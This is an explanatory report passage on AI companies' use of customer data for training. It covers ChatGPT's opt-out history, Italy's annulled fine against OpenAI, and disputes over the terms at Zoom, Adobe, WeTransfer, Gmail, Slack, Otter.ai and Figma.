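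*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company at first could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said an investigation had confirmed that their recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result, according to *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (Research POP, 2026), which summarises a report in the journal *Science*. As summarised there, the assurance covers only "recent" activity and leaves open whether activity from the earlier months of the project had any influence.

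The other dispute involved Anthropic, which had announced the discovery of an enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said that he and his colleagues had long worked on such systems and had given Claude unpublished drafts. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts. Its help pages say that it may train on the chats of people who allow it, so the reply may have referred to particular models or accounts. According to Research POP, neither researcher claimed to have proof. The extraction tests could not provide any, because they detect copied passages, and a model could use a method learned from someone's drafts without repeating a sentence.

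People sometimes mistake two other exposures for training leaks, but in both, outsiders gain access to stored conversations and the model's weights are not involved. In 2025, search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links, so strangers could find them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) points out that anyone with such a link can read the conversation until the user deletes it. The other exposure comes from the copyright case that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI. In 2025 a court ordered the company to keep its customers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers and ended on 26 September 2025, though the company still stores some chats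 from April to September of that year. The plaintiffs also demanded a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected, and said that it was removing identifying details and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants would get access. On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026).

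## ChatGPT's default setting and the Italian case, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations by default since it launched the service on 30 November 2022. At first it told users this only vaguely. During 2023 it changed the wording and the controls, partly under pressure from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante fined the company €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, ruling that the Irish authority had jurisdiction. Neither the Garante nor the court settled whether OpenAI may train on its users' chats.

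### What users learned at launch

Before new users could type anything, OpenAI warned them in a pop-up window that its AI trainers might review conversations to improve its systems, and asked them not to share sensitive information. The warning did not mention training a model on what they wrote. Users who wanted to keep their chats out of training had to write to OpenAI's support staff until February 2023, when the company introduced an online form.

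OpenAI gave this account in its defence, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision imposing the fine, sets out at length. The company also argued that its privacy policy of 14 March 2023 covered training by listing purposes such as to "improve and/or analyze the Services" and to "conduct research". It had two help pages on the subject as well.

OpenAI used the chats for fine-tuning. It told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the earlier and much larger stage of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and the rest from data sets it had licensed or produced itself. OpenAI said it detached chats from users' accounts and filtered out identifiers before fine-tuning on them. People, including contractors, then read users' messages to check that the labelled examples contained no identifiable or sensitive requests.

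### One rule for businesses, another for consumers

Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could train on data sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies build its models into their own software, unless the customer opted out. From that date it could train on the data only if the customer opted in, and it normally deleted the data after 30 days.

The new rule did not cover the ChatGPT website. OpenAI needed a bank's agreement to train on a customer's letter that the bank's software sent through the API, but if a bank employee pasted the same letter into ChatGPT, OpenAI could train on it unless that employee had objected. Companies could not buy a version of ChatGPT covered by the new rule until August 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise.

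Consumers got more ways to refuse over the next year, but the default stayed the same:

| Date | Control | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Message to support | The user asked OpenAI's staff to exclude their chats from training |
| February 2023 | Online form | The user made the same request without writing to support |
| 25 April 2023 | History switch | OpenAI did not train on chats started while history was off, did not list them in the sidebar, and deleted them after 30 days |
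| April 2024 | Separate training switch | The user could refuse training and still have a chat history |
| April 2024 | Temporary chats | The user could keep a single conversation out of both training and the history, and OpenAI deleted it within 30 days |

OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* introduced the history switch as an easier alternative to the existing opt-out process. The switch was easier to find because it was in the app's settings, under "Data Controls" according to Proskauer's *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training*. But it combined chat history and training, two choices that have little to do with each other. Users who wanted to go back to earlier conversations had to let OpenAI train on new ones, or know about the older form, which stopped training and left the history in place. OpenAI separated the two choices a year later.

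People at OpenAI could still read a chat held with history turned off, because the company reserved the right to review it for signs of abuse during the 30 days before deletion.

### Amazon's warning and Samsung's source code

Employers voiced concern before regulators did. In January 2023 Business Insider reported that a corporate lawyer at Amazon had told employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code they were working on. The lawyer warned that OpenAI might train a later version on their inputs. The lawyer had already seen ChatGPT answers that closely resembled existing Amazon material.

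The report showed that Amazon was worried, but not that ChatGPT had learned anything from Amazon's employees. OpenAI had trained the underlying model mostly on text written before 2022, and Amazon's public documents and job interview questions were widely available online. Programmers solving the same routine problem also often write similar code. OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on some early chats by January, but nobody produced an answer that could only have come from such a chat.

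Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within three weeks, according to the magazine Economist Korea, employees had given it confidential material on three occasions. One pasted in source code from a faulty database program and asked for a fix. Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third turned a recorded meeting into text and asked for minutes. Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or about 340 Korean characters. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on other companies' servers.

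Many headlines called this a leak. The material did leave Samsung's control, and the consumer default allowed OpenAI to train on it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so, or that ChatGPT gave any of the code to another user. If OpenAI did train on the code, it would have been a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, and the extraction experiments suggest that a passage that appears only once in training is hard to recover. Samsung's concern about deletion was better founded, because a company that opted out after discovering the problem could keep later chats out of training but could not check what had happened to the earlier ones.

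### The bug of 20 March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of another person's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source program that connected ChatGPT's server to a cache of user information.

The server sent its requests to the store over shared connections, and the answers came back in the same order. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection, possibly from a different user, received that answer. Usually it was the wrong kind of data and the user got an error message, but occasionally it was the right kind and the user saw somebody else's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that caused many more cancellations.

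Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of another person's new chat. The bug may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, last four card digits and card expiry dates of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had actually reached someone else. According to the Garante, the bug might have affected 440 people in Italy.

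The bug had nothing to do with training, but it led a regulator to examine how OpenAI trained its models.

### Italy's order and OpenAI's changes

The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the bug. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from the country. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it used and appeared to have no legal basis for training. It added that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the minimum age was 13.

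On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Those that bore on training required the company to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- show users a link to this notice before they signed up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose either consent or legitimate interests;
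- give users an easily accessible way to object, if it chose legitimate interests;
- let people who did not use ChatGPT object to the use of data that OpenAI had obtained about them elsewhere;
- run a media campaign, agreed with the Garante, to tell Italians that it had probably collected their data for training.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again the same day. The Garante had allowed the company to use either consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, which, unlike consent, let it comply with the order while leaving training on unless a user objected.

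The history switch had appeared worldwide three days earlier. The timing suggests that the Garante probably had some influence on it, but OpenAI's letter to the authority named an online form, not the switch, as the way for users to object. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have introduced the privacy notice, the opt-out mechanism and the age checks voluntarily. This is too strong for the opt-out, since users had been able to opt out through a form since February. But OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object before the Garante stepped in.

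For the media campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers on 15 May, and *La Repubblica* printed an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and judged the company's later proposals unlikely to reach the intended public.

### The decision of November 2024

The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December. It found five violations, two of which concerned training directly.

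The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. The company had started the necessary assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without expecting it to become a major consumer service. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered the service and started using it. The Garante answered that the test is a company's decision to offer a service, and OpenAI had offered ChatGPT worldwide from the first day.

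This finding covers only OpenAI's failure to settle and document its legal basis in time. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI eventually documented, can justify training on users' chats. It regarded that as a continuing matter and sent the file to Ireland's authority, so the question would have remained open even if the fine had survived.

The other finding on training concerned the privacy policy, which referred to improving services. The Garante considered that users could not be expected to understand that this included training generative AI, a new and unusual purpose, because online companies commonly use such wording for ordinary maintenance. OpenAI had mentioned trainers in the pop-up and training in its help pages, but the Garante held that the information belonged in the privacy policy first and that other notices could only add to it. The policy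 was also available only in English, and the sign-up page displayed the link too late for people to read it before entering their details. South Korea's regulator had reasoned similarly when it rejected Scatter Lab's clause on "new service development".

OpenAI also pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and articles it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have read them. It added that OpenAI could hardly expect people to have done so while also saying that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it.

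The remaining violations were less closely tied to training. OpenAI had reported the March bug to the Irish authority within the required 72 hours, assuming Ireland would pass the report on. But it had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it should have told the Garante directly. It also had not checked users' ages before the March 2023 order, and it had not run the media campaign as instructed.

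Besides the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000. Cross-Border Data Forum found the violations hard to dispute but also questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company that built a face recognition database from billions of photos on the web.

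### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. The order to run a campaign had been on hold since OpenAI filed its case.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. The court did not examine the other nine grounds, which included the legal basis, the privacy policy and the size of the fine. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had committed the violations.

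The judgment depends on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. If a company has an establishment in one EU country and its data processing affects people in several, it deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. This "lead authority" makes the decisions, and the other authorities can comment and object. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act in its own territory.

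OpenAI moved from the second position to the first while the Italian case was under way:

- On 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, it set up a subsidiary in Dublin, OpenAI Ireland.
- On 26 January 2024 the Garante opened formal proceedings.
- On 15 February 2024 Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the EU.
- On 2 November 2024 the Garante adopted its decision.

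The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January, but held that it should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary gained recognition three weeks later. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The opinion says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an establishment before a final decision. The court treated the opinion as authoritative guidance, although it is not binding law.

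The Garante countered that the Board's opinion dealt with continuing violations. It had passed those to Ireland and kept the violations that were already complete before February 2024. The court noted that, according to the text, the question arises "mainly" for continuing violations, which does not exclude the others. It added that if competence depended on the type of violation, a judge would have to analyse the violations before knowing who was allowed to investigate them, and one case could be split between several authorities, as had happened here. Lastly, other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

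WSGR, the US law firm that represented OpenAI together with an Italian firm, presented the ruling as a victory in a landmark case. In practical terms, OpenAI won completely, since the ruling overturned both the fine and the campaign order. The lawsuit did not cover the 2023 emergency order, which had led to most of the changes to ChatGPT.

### Who can still decide the case

The court did not say whether Ireland may punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish establishment. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the data protection lawyers Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment. For example, OpenAI's 72 hours for reporting the bug to the Garante ran out on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI Ireland existed. Under the judgment Italy can no longer punish the failure to report, and Ireland had no connection with OpenAI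 when it happened. Christakis and Monga conclude that possibly no authority in the EU can act on the launch period, and want the EU's Court of Justice to clarify the rule.

They also warn that other companies could use the same route. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. If it opened one and had it recognised shortly before the first fine, every pending case would fail under the Rome court's reasoning.

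There is little evidence that OpenAI planned it this way. It set up the Irish company six days before the Garante's order, and said it had been working on this before the bug. Large US technology companies commonly run their European business from Dublin. But OpenAI had something to gain from the change, and ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described it as an apparent effort to reduce friction with regulators across the EU. The weakness that Christakis and Monga describe does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

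Privacy campaigners distrust the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) quotes noyb, an Austrian privacy group, as saying that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the billions of euros in fines it has issued. This is partly because companies are contesting the largest fines in court.

The Data Protection Commission has had the Garante's file on the legal basis for training since the end of 2024, but does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry into it or published any finding. It closed one complaint against OpenAI Ireland, which came from the Netherlands. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), the parties settled and the complaint was withdrawn, so the Commission made no finding on the merits. Other countries have not produced a decision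 either. Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator recalls an official from another authority announcing, shortly after the Italian fine, that its own decision on OpenAI was ready, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

As of 28 May 2026, when the full reasoning became public, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. A successful appeal would reopen the dispute over the nine grounds that the Rome court did not rule on, but the question of legitimate interests would remain with Ireland.

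### Other Italian fines on chatbot makers

Christakis and Monga, like PPC Land, call the OpenAI fine the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, but it is not the only one imposed on a generative AI company. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for violations resembling OpenAI's. Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by February 2023, when the Garante first blocked the app in Italy, and it had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The Garante also opened an investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

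In July 2026, four months after the Rome judgment, the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000 over Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists shortcomings in the information given to users and in the protection of minors, along with a late risk assessment. The company was also late in appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an establishment in the EU, which would explain why the Garante could still act alone.

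Cross-Border Data Forum claims, more carefully, that Italy's decision was the only final one in Europe about the months when ChatGPT and similar services first reached the public. The Replika and Character.AI fines do not contradict that. Italy's decision has since been annulled, so no such decision remains in force.

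## Changed terms at meeting, office and file services, 2023 to 2026

The Garante faulted OpenAI because readers of its privacy policy could not tell that the company trained on their chats. Between 2023 and 2025, users of Zoom, Slack, Adobe, WeTransfer and Gmail instead read a broad clause or a reworded setting and concluded that the company was training AI on their private files or calls. Nobody has produced evidence that Zoom, Adobe, WeTransfer or Gmail was doing so. Slack did use customers' data, but only to train small models that rank and suggest things. People have also sued the meeting transcriber Otter.ai and the design tool Figma over training that the companies' own documents describe.

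| Service | What started the dispute | What the company says about training | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, August 2023 | New terms that mentioned AI training | None on calls, chats or files | Mistaken alarm |
| Adobe, June 2024 | A compulsory pop-up about access to files | No generative AI trained on customers' files | Mistaken alarm |
| WeTransfer, July 2025 | New terms that mentioned machine learning | None on files | Mistaken alarm |
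| Gmail, November 2025 | Reworded settings for "smart features" | Gemini not trained on emails | Mistaken alarm |
| Slack, May 2024 | A policy page on developing models from customers' data | Models for search and suggestions, but no text generators | Use limited to smaller predictive models |
| Otter.ai, August 2025 | A lawsuit over recorded meetings | Training on recordings without identifiers | Confirmed use, consent in dispute |
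| Figma, November 2025 | A lawsuit over customers' designs | Training on some customers' designs since August 2024 | Confirmed use, consent in dispute |

The "mistaken alarm" label is based largely on the companies' own statements, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Zoom and Adobe at least put their denials in their contracts with users.

### Why the clauses are so broad

A service that handles other people's files needs permission to copy them. When someone sends a photo through WeTransfer, the company stores a copy on its servers, delivers another to the recipient and may show a small preview. Copyright law reserves such acts for the photo's owner, so the terms of service include a licence. Adobe's licence let the company "use, reproduce, publicly display, distribute, modify" and translate users' content and create new works from it, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Adobe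 clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) reports that Scott Belsky, then Adobe's chief strategy officer, gave thumbnails as an example of why the company needs to use customers' data.

Read literally, the same words would also let a company copy the file into a training set. Users cannot tell from the licence alone whether the company plans to make thumbnails or train a model.

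### Zoom's three versions

In March 2023 Zoom rewrote the section of its terms on the ownership and use of content. According to Mozilla Foundation (2023), the new text let Zoom process "Customer Content" for "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training". Dataconomy (2023) describes a second clause that also let Zoom use "Service Generated Data", information its systems produce about how people use the service, for algorithms and models.

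The change drew little attention until August, when the website Stack Diary reported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found no clear way to opt out and noted that people were especially worried about therapy sessions and legal matters. On 7 August Zoom replied that it was not training on customers' calls. It said it had only wanted the rights it needed for extras such as meeting recordings. It also changed the terms to say it would not train its models on audio, video or chat content without the customer's consent.

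That raised the question of how customers gave consent. The next day, a user on Zoom's forum asked when they were supposed to give it (*Updated Terms and Services*, 2023). Account owners and administrators decide whether to switch on AI features such as automatic meeting summaries, and the other participants get a notice (Zoom, 2023). If consent to training had worked the same way, a clinic could have agreed on behalf of its patients.

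On 11 August Zoom removed the exception for consent. It now said that it did not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments, poll results or similar material to train its own or anyone else's AI models. The list does not mention Service Generated Data. The changes to the online terms did not affect the separate contracts of large companies, schools and healthcare providers that buy directly from Zoom.

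### Adobe and WeTransfer

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, changed its terms on 17 February 2024. Thacker (2024) reports that most users noticed only in June, when a pop-up required them to accept the terms before they could keep using their software. According to GZERO Media's *AI is changing the fine print on your favorite services*, the terms said that Adobe might access users' content "through both automated and manual methods", including machine learning. The pop-up did not explain the reason for this access, and many users suspected that Adobe wanted their work for AI training.

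Adobe answered on 10 June. PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024) quotes Belsky and the company's general counsel, Dana Rao, as writing that Adobe had never trained generative AI on customer content. On 18 June the company updated its terms to promise that it would not.

Adobe's promise has two limits. As worded on 10 June, it covers generative AI, so it does not clearly rule out training smaller models such as Slack's. It also does not cover Adobe Stock, a marketplace for pictures. Adobe says it trains Firefly, its image generator, on licensed content including Adobe Stock, under a separate agreement that pays contributors. Photographers who sold pictures there may therefore have supplied training data, while by Adobe's account those who only edited pictures in Photoshop did not.

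WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files, announced new terms on 1 July 2025, to take effect on 8 August. The terms gave the company a perpetual licence to use files for "operating, developing, commercializing, and improving the Service or new technologies", including to improve machine learning models (PPC Land, 2025). Photographers, film-makers and other creative professionals often use WeTransfer for confidential work, and some threatened a boycott. WeTransfer told the press that it did not sell or share customers' files or use them to train AI, according to City AM's *WeTransfer forced to clarify AI data policy after user backlash*.

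On 15 July, before the new terms took effect, WeTransfer replaced the clause. Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* quotes the new version, which allows WeTransfer to use files for "operating, developing, and improving the Service" and no longer contains the words "perpetual", "commercializing" and "machine learning". The new clause resembles the wording about improving services that the Garante considered too vague to inform ChatGPT users about training. Unlike Zoom and Adobe, WeTransfer did not add a promise not to train to its terms, so its clearest commitment is its statement to the press.

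Companies have since tried harder to explain their terms. According to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use*, WeTransfer admitted that it had "been unclear" and published an explanation without legal language. The video editing service CapCut added a similar page after complaints about its own terms.

### Gmail's smart features

Gmail scans emails to run what Google calls smart features. These features caused alarm in November 2025, soon after Google reworded their settings and moved them to a more visible place. On 20 November Dave Jones, who makes YouTube videos about technology, warned on X that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users to giving it access to their messages. The post reached 7.9 million views, according to PPC Land (2025). The security company Malwarebytes published instructions for turning the features off.

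Google responded the next day that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025) reproduces the statement. Malwarebytes then examined Google's documentation and corrected its article, writing that it had "contributed to a perfect storm of misunderstanding", according to Feedbagel's *Clarification*, a summary of the correction. The Gmail alarm is the best documented mistake of the four because one of the publications that spread the claim checked it and withdrew it. However, Google's denial mentions only Gemini, not any smaller models behind the smart features.

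Two Google users alleged in a proposed class action filed in 2025 that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet but later switched it on by default. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new version. Federal courts require plaintiffs to have suffered a concrete harm, and they had described what Gemini could read in their accounts without identifying anything it had read. Wen (2026) concludes more generally that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

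This requirement is especially hard to meet in disputes about training, because individual users have no practical way to test whether a company trained a model on their messages.

### Slack: ranking channels with customers' data

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. In April 2024, Slack's *Privacy Principles* stated that to develop AI models, its systems "analyze Customer Data (e.g. messages, content, and files)". The contract terms that Slack (2024) issued that month allowed it to use customers' data "to train models" for any service or feature the customer had access to, without limiting the type of model. Training was on by default, and only the owner of a company's Slack workspace could opt out, by emailing Slack with a prescribed subject line.

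Devlin's *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar* (2024) reports that Corey Quinn, an executive at DuckBill Group, drew attention to the policy in a post on X in May. Many people assumed that Slack was using customer data to train Slack AI, a paid add-on that answers users' questions. Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) told staff and students that a viral post had "erroneously suggested" this.

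Slack had been training models since 2017, but for simpler jobs, such as ranking search results and suggesting channels, emoji and completions for half-typed names. In a post first published on 17 May 2024, Slack (2025) explained that these models use numbers computed from customers' activity. Slack's channel suggestions show how this differs from training a text generator.

Suppose a company has an open channel about a takeover, in which someone has written "The Heron bid is 40 million euros". Slack wants to decide whether to suggest the channel to an employee named Ana. It does so roughly as follows:

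1. A separate model, which its makers did not train on Slack messages, compares the channel's topic with Ana's interests and produces a number, say 0.8.
2. Slack's systems count other things, such as how many of Ana's closest colleagues are members (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) and how busy the channel is (0.4).
3. Slack's own model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.
4. Slack suggests the channels with the highest totals and records whether Ana joins them.

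Slack has not published its formula, but a simple version might be:

score = 2 × topic match + 1.5 × colleagues + 0.5 × activity

The takeover channel scores 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.7. A busy channel about office plants, with a topic match of 0.1, colleagues at 0.2 and activity at 0.9, scores 0.95, so Slack suggests the takeover channel first. If Ana ignores it and joins the plant channel, the training program slightly lowers the weights for topic match and colleagues and raises the weight for activity.

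In this example, only three weights remain from Ana's choice after training. They cannot contain the price of the Heron bid, because the model never received the sentence. Slack could use the same weights for every customer without passing one company's messages to another.

A text generator trained on the same channel would process the sentence itself, which would make "40 million euros" a more likely ending to "The Heron bid is". The model might also memorise the figure, as Carlini and colleagues' model memorised the number planted in its training data.

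Slack's other models work similarly. Its emoji feature may use an outside model to classify the mood of a message. Slack's model then uses only how often people in that workspace react to cheerful messages with a particular emoji. Its search model learns from data such as how often people have clicked on a result. Autocomplete, however, suggests actual phrases from common messages in the user's own workspace. Like Lee Luda, it stores real people's sentences, but it shows them only to colleagues.

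Slack said that its models did not access the content of messages, but stated in its policy that its systems analysed messages. Both statements can be true if other software reads the messages and passes only numbers to the models. Slack's explanation is technically plausible, but customers cannot check it.

The new version of Slack's *Privacy Principles* added that the company does not develop "LLMs or other generative models using customer data". LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Slack AI runs models trained by other companies on Slack's own cloud servers. These models process a customer's messages to answer a question, but their weights do not change and they keep nothing afterwards.

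Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, pointed out that organisations still had to opt out if they did not want Slack to train on their messages and files. Slack defends this default, saying that training is safe and improves the product. It says that one customer opting out makes little difference, but that the models would get worse if many did.

### Otter.ai and recorded meetings

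Otter.ai's software joins, records and transcribes online meetings. On 15 August 2025 Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, filed a proposed class action against the company. According to Michigan Public (2025), Brewer alleges that Otter's notetaker does not by default ask participants for permission to record, or tell them that Otter uses the recordings to improve its AI.

The court has since combined this suit with others. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the joint complaint, in which the plaintiffs add that Otter takes screenshots and creates voiceprints, numerical descriptions of a voice that let it recognise a speaker across meetings. They say Otter trains its speech recognition and other AI models on the recordings and transcripts.

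Otter's privacy policy confirms part of this. According to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, the policy describes recordings as "de-identified" and mentions human review of some of them to improve the training data. Otter asks the user to allow that review by ticking a box after the meeting, and leaves it to the user to get everyone else's permission. People who join a colleague's call are thus in much the same position as those whose partners submitted their chats to Science of Love. Otter does not explain how it removes identifiers, and according to the complaint, even sophisticated methods are unreliable.

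The plaintiffs also object to how long Otter keeps the conversations. Otter states in its policy that it retains data as long as necessary for its stated purposes, and in a separate passage it lists AI training as one of them. Since training has no natural end, the plaintiffs read the two passages together as permission to keep recordings indefinitely.

Otter argued that it only provided a service for the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee rejected both arguments at this stage, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) and Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). She allowed the claims under the federal and California wiretapping laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law to proceed.

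The alleged training was important to the California claim because the law treats a tool that a participant uses to record a call differently from an outsider who listens in. If Otter only made transcripts for the host, it could argue that it was the host's tool. But the plaintiffs alleged that it kept the conversations and used them for its own business, including to develop machine learning models, and the judge held that this could make it an eavesdropper. Training had played only a minor part in the Siri and Google Assistant lawsuits.

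The ruling came five weeks after Google won the Gemini case in the same federal district. The plaintiffs suing Otter did better on the question of harm because they alleged that the company had recorded, transcribed and kept their own conversations. They did not have to show that a model had learned anything from those conversations.

Judge Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to the participants' computers. According to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), she also found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. She gave them permission to amend the complaint. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that Otter broke any law.

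In July 2026, a proposed class action accused Granola, another notetaker, of recording people without their consent. Granola captures audio directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting to alert the others. In October, Bleicher and Landis (2026) reported in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that plaintiffs were continuing to bring such claims against voice agents, notetakers and built-in assistants.

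### Figma and its customers' designs

Figma, a service for designing websites and apps, told customers in an email, *Updates to our terms for AI* (2024), that from 15 August it would train on their content to improve its AI features. Training would be on for teams on the free Starter plan and the Professional plan unless an administrator switched it off. The email said that customers agreed to the new terms by continuing to use Figma, "including keeping your files with us".

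Content training was off by default for customers on the Organization and Enterprise plans because their contracts contained more restrictions, according to Figma's *Control AI features and content training settings* (2025). This resembled OpenAI's split between businesses and consumers, although many people on Figma's cheaper plans also used it for work. An administrator who opts out later protects only new files and edits. Figma says that it removes identifiers and sensitive information from text and images, and that its models learn general design patterns, not customers' ideas. It works with outside companies such as OpenAI to build and fine-tune models, but does not let them train their own models on customers' designs.

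On 21 November 2025 Raza Khan, a start-up founder, filed a proposed class action against Figma. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025), he alleges that Figma "never asked its customers for permission" and broke promises, made over several years, not to use their data for its own purposes. Figma replied that it does not train on customer data without "explicit authorization", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training*. This is hard to reconcile with the email unless Figma counts leaving the setting on as authorisation, even when the administrator never read the email.

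No court has examined the dispute. In May 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent Khan to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports that Khan had accepted terms under which the arbitrator also decides whether the dispute belongs in arbitration. In June two law firms were advertising for other people with possible claims, according to Waite (2026), whose article is a paid advertisement for the firms. They wanted people who had held a free or Professional account before 15 August 2024, and so had signed up before the new terms applied.

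### The FTC's two warnings

Early in 2024, the FTC published two posts about such practices. In the first, on 9 January, it warned that AI companies must keep their promises about training wherever they make them. By that reasoning, WeTransfer's statement to the press could matter even though its terms contain no such promise. The FTC also warned in the post that misleading customers about data could harm competition. The post is not legally binding, as the privacy lawyer Libbie Canter points out.

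The FTC's February post on changes to terms described a conflict of interest. AI companies want more data, and their own users are often the easiest source, but the companies collected that data under earlier privacy promises. They may be tempted to rewrite those promises quietly. Users may then have little choice, because switching to another service can be difficult.

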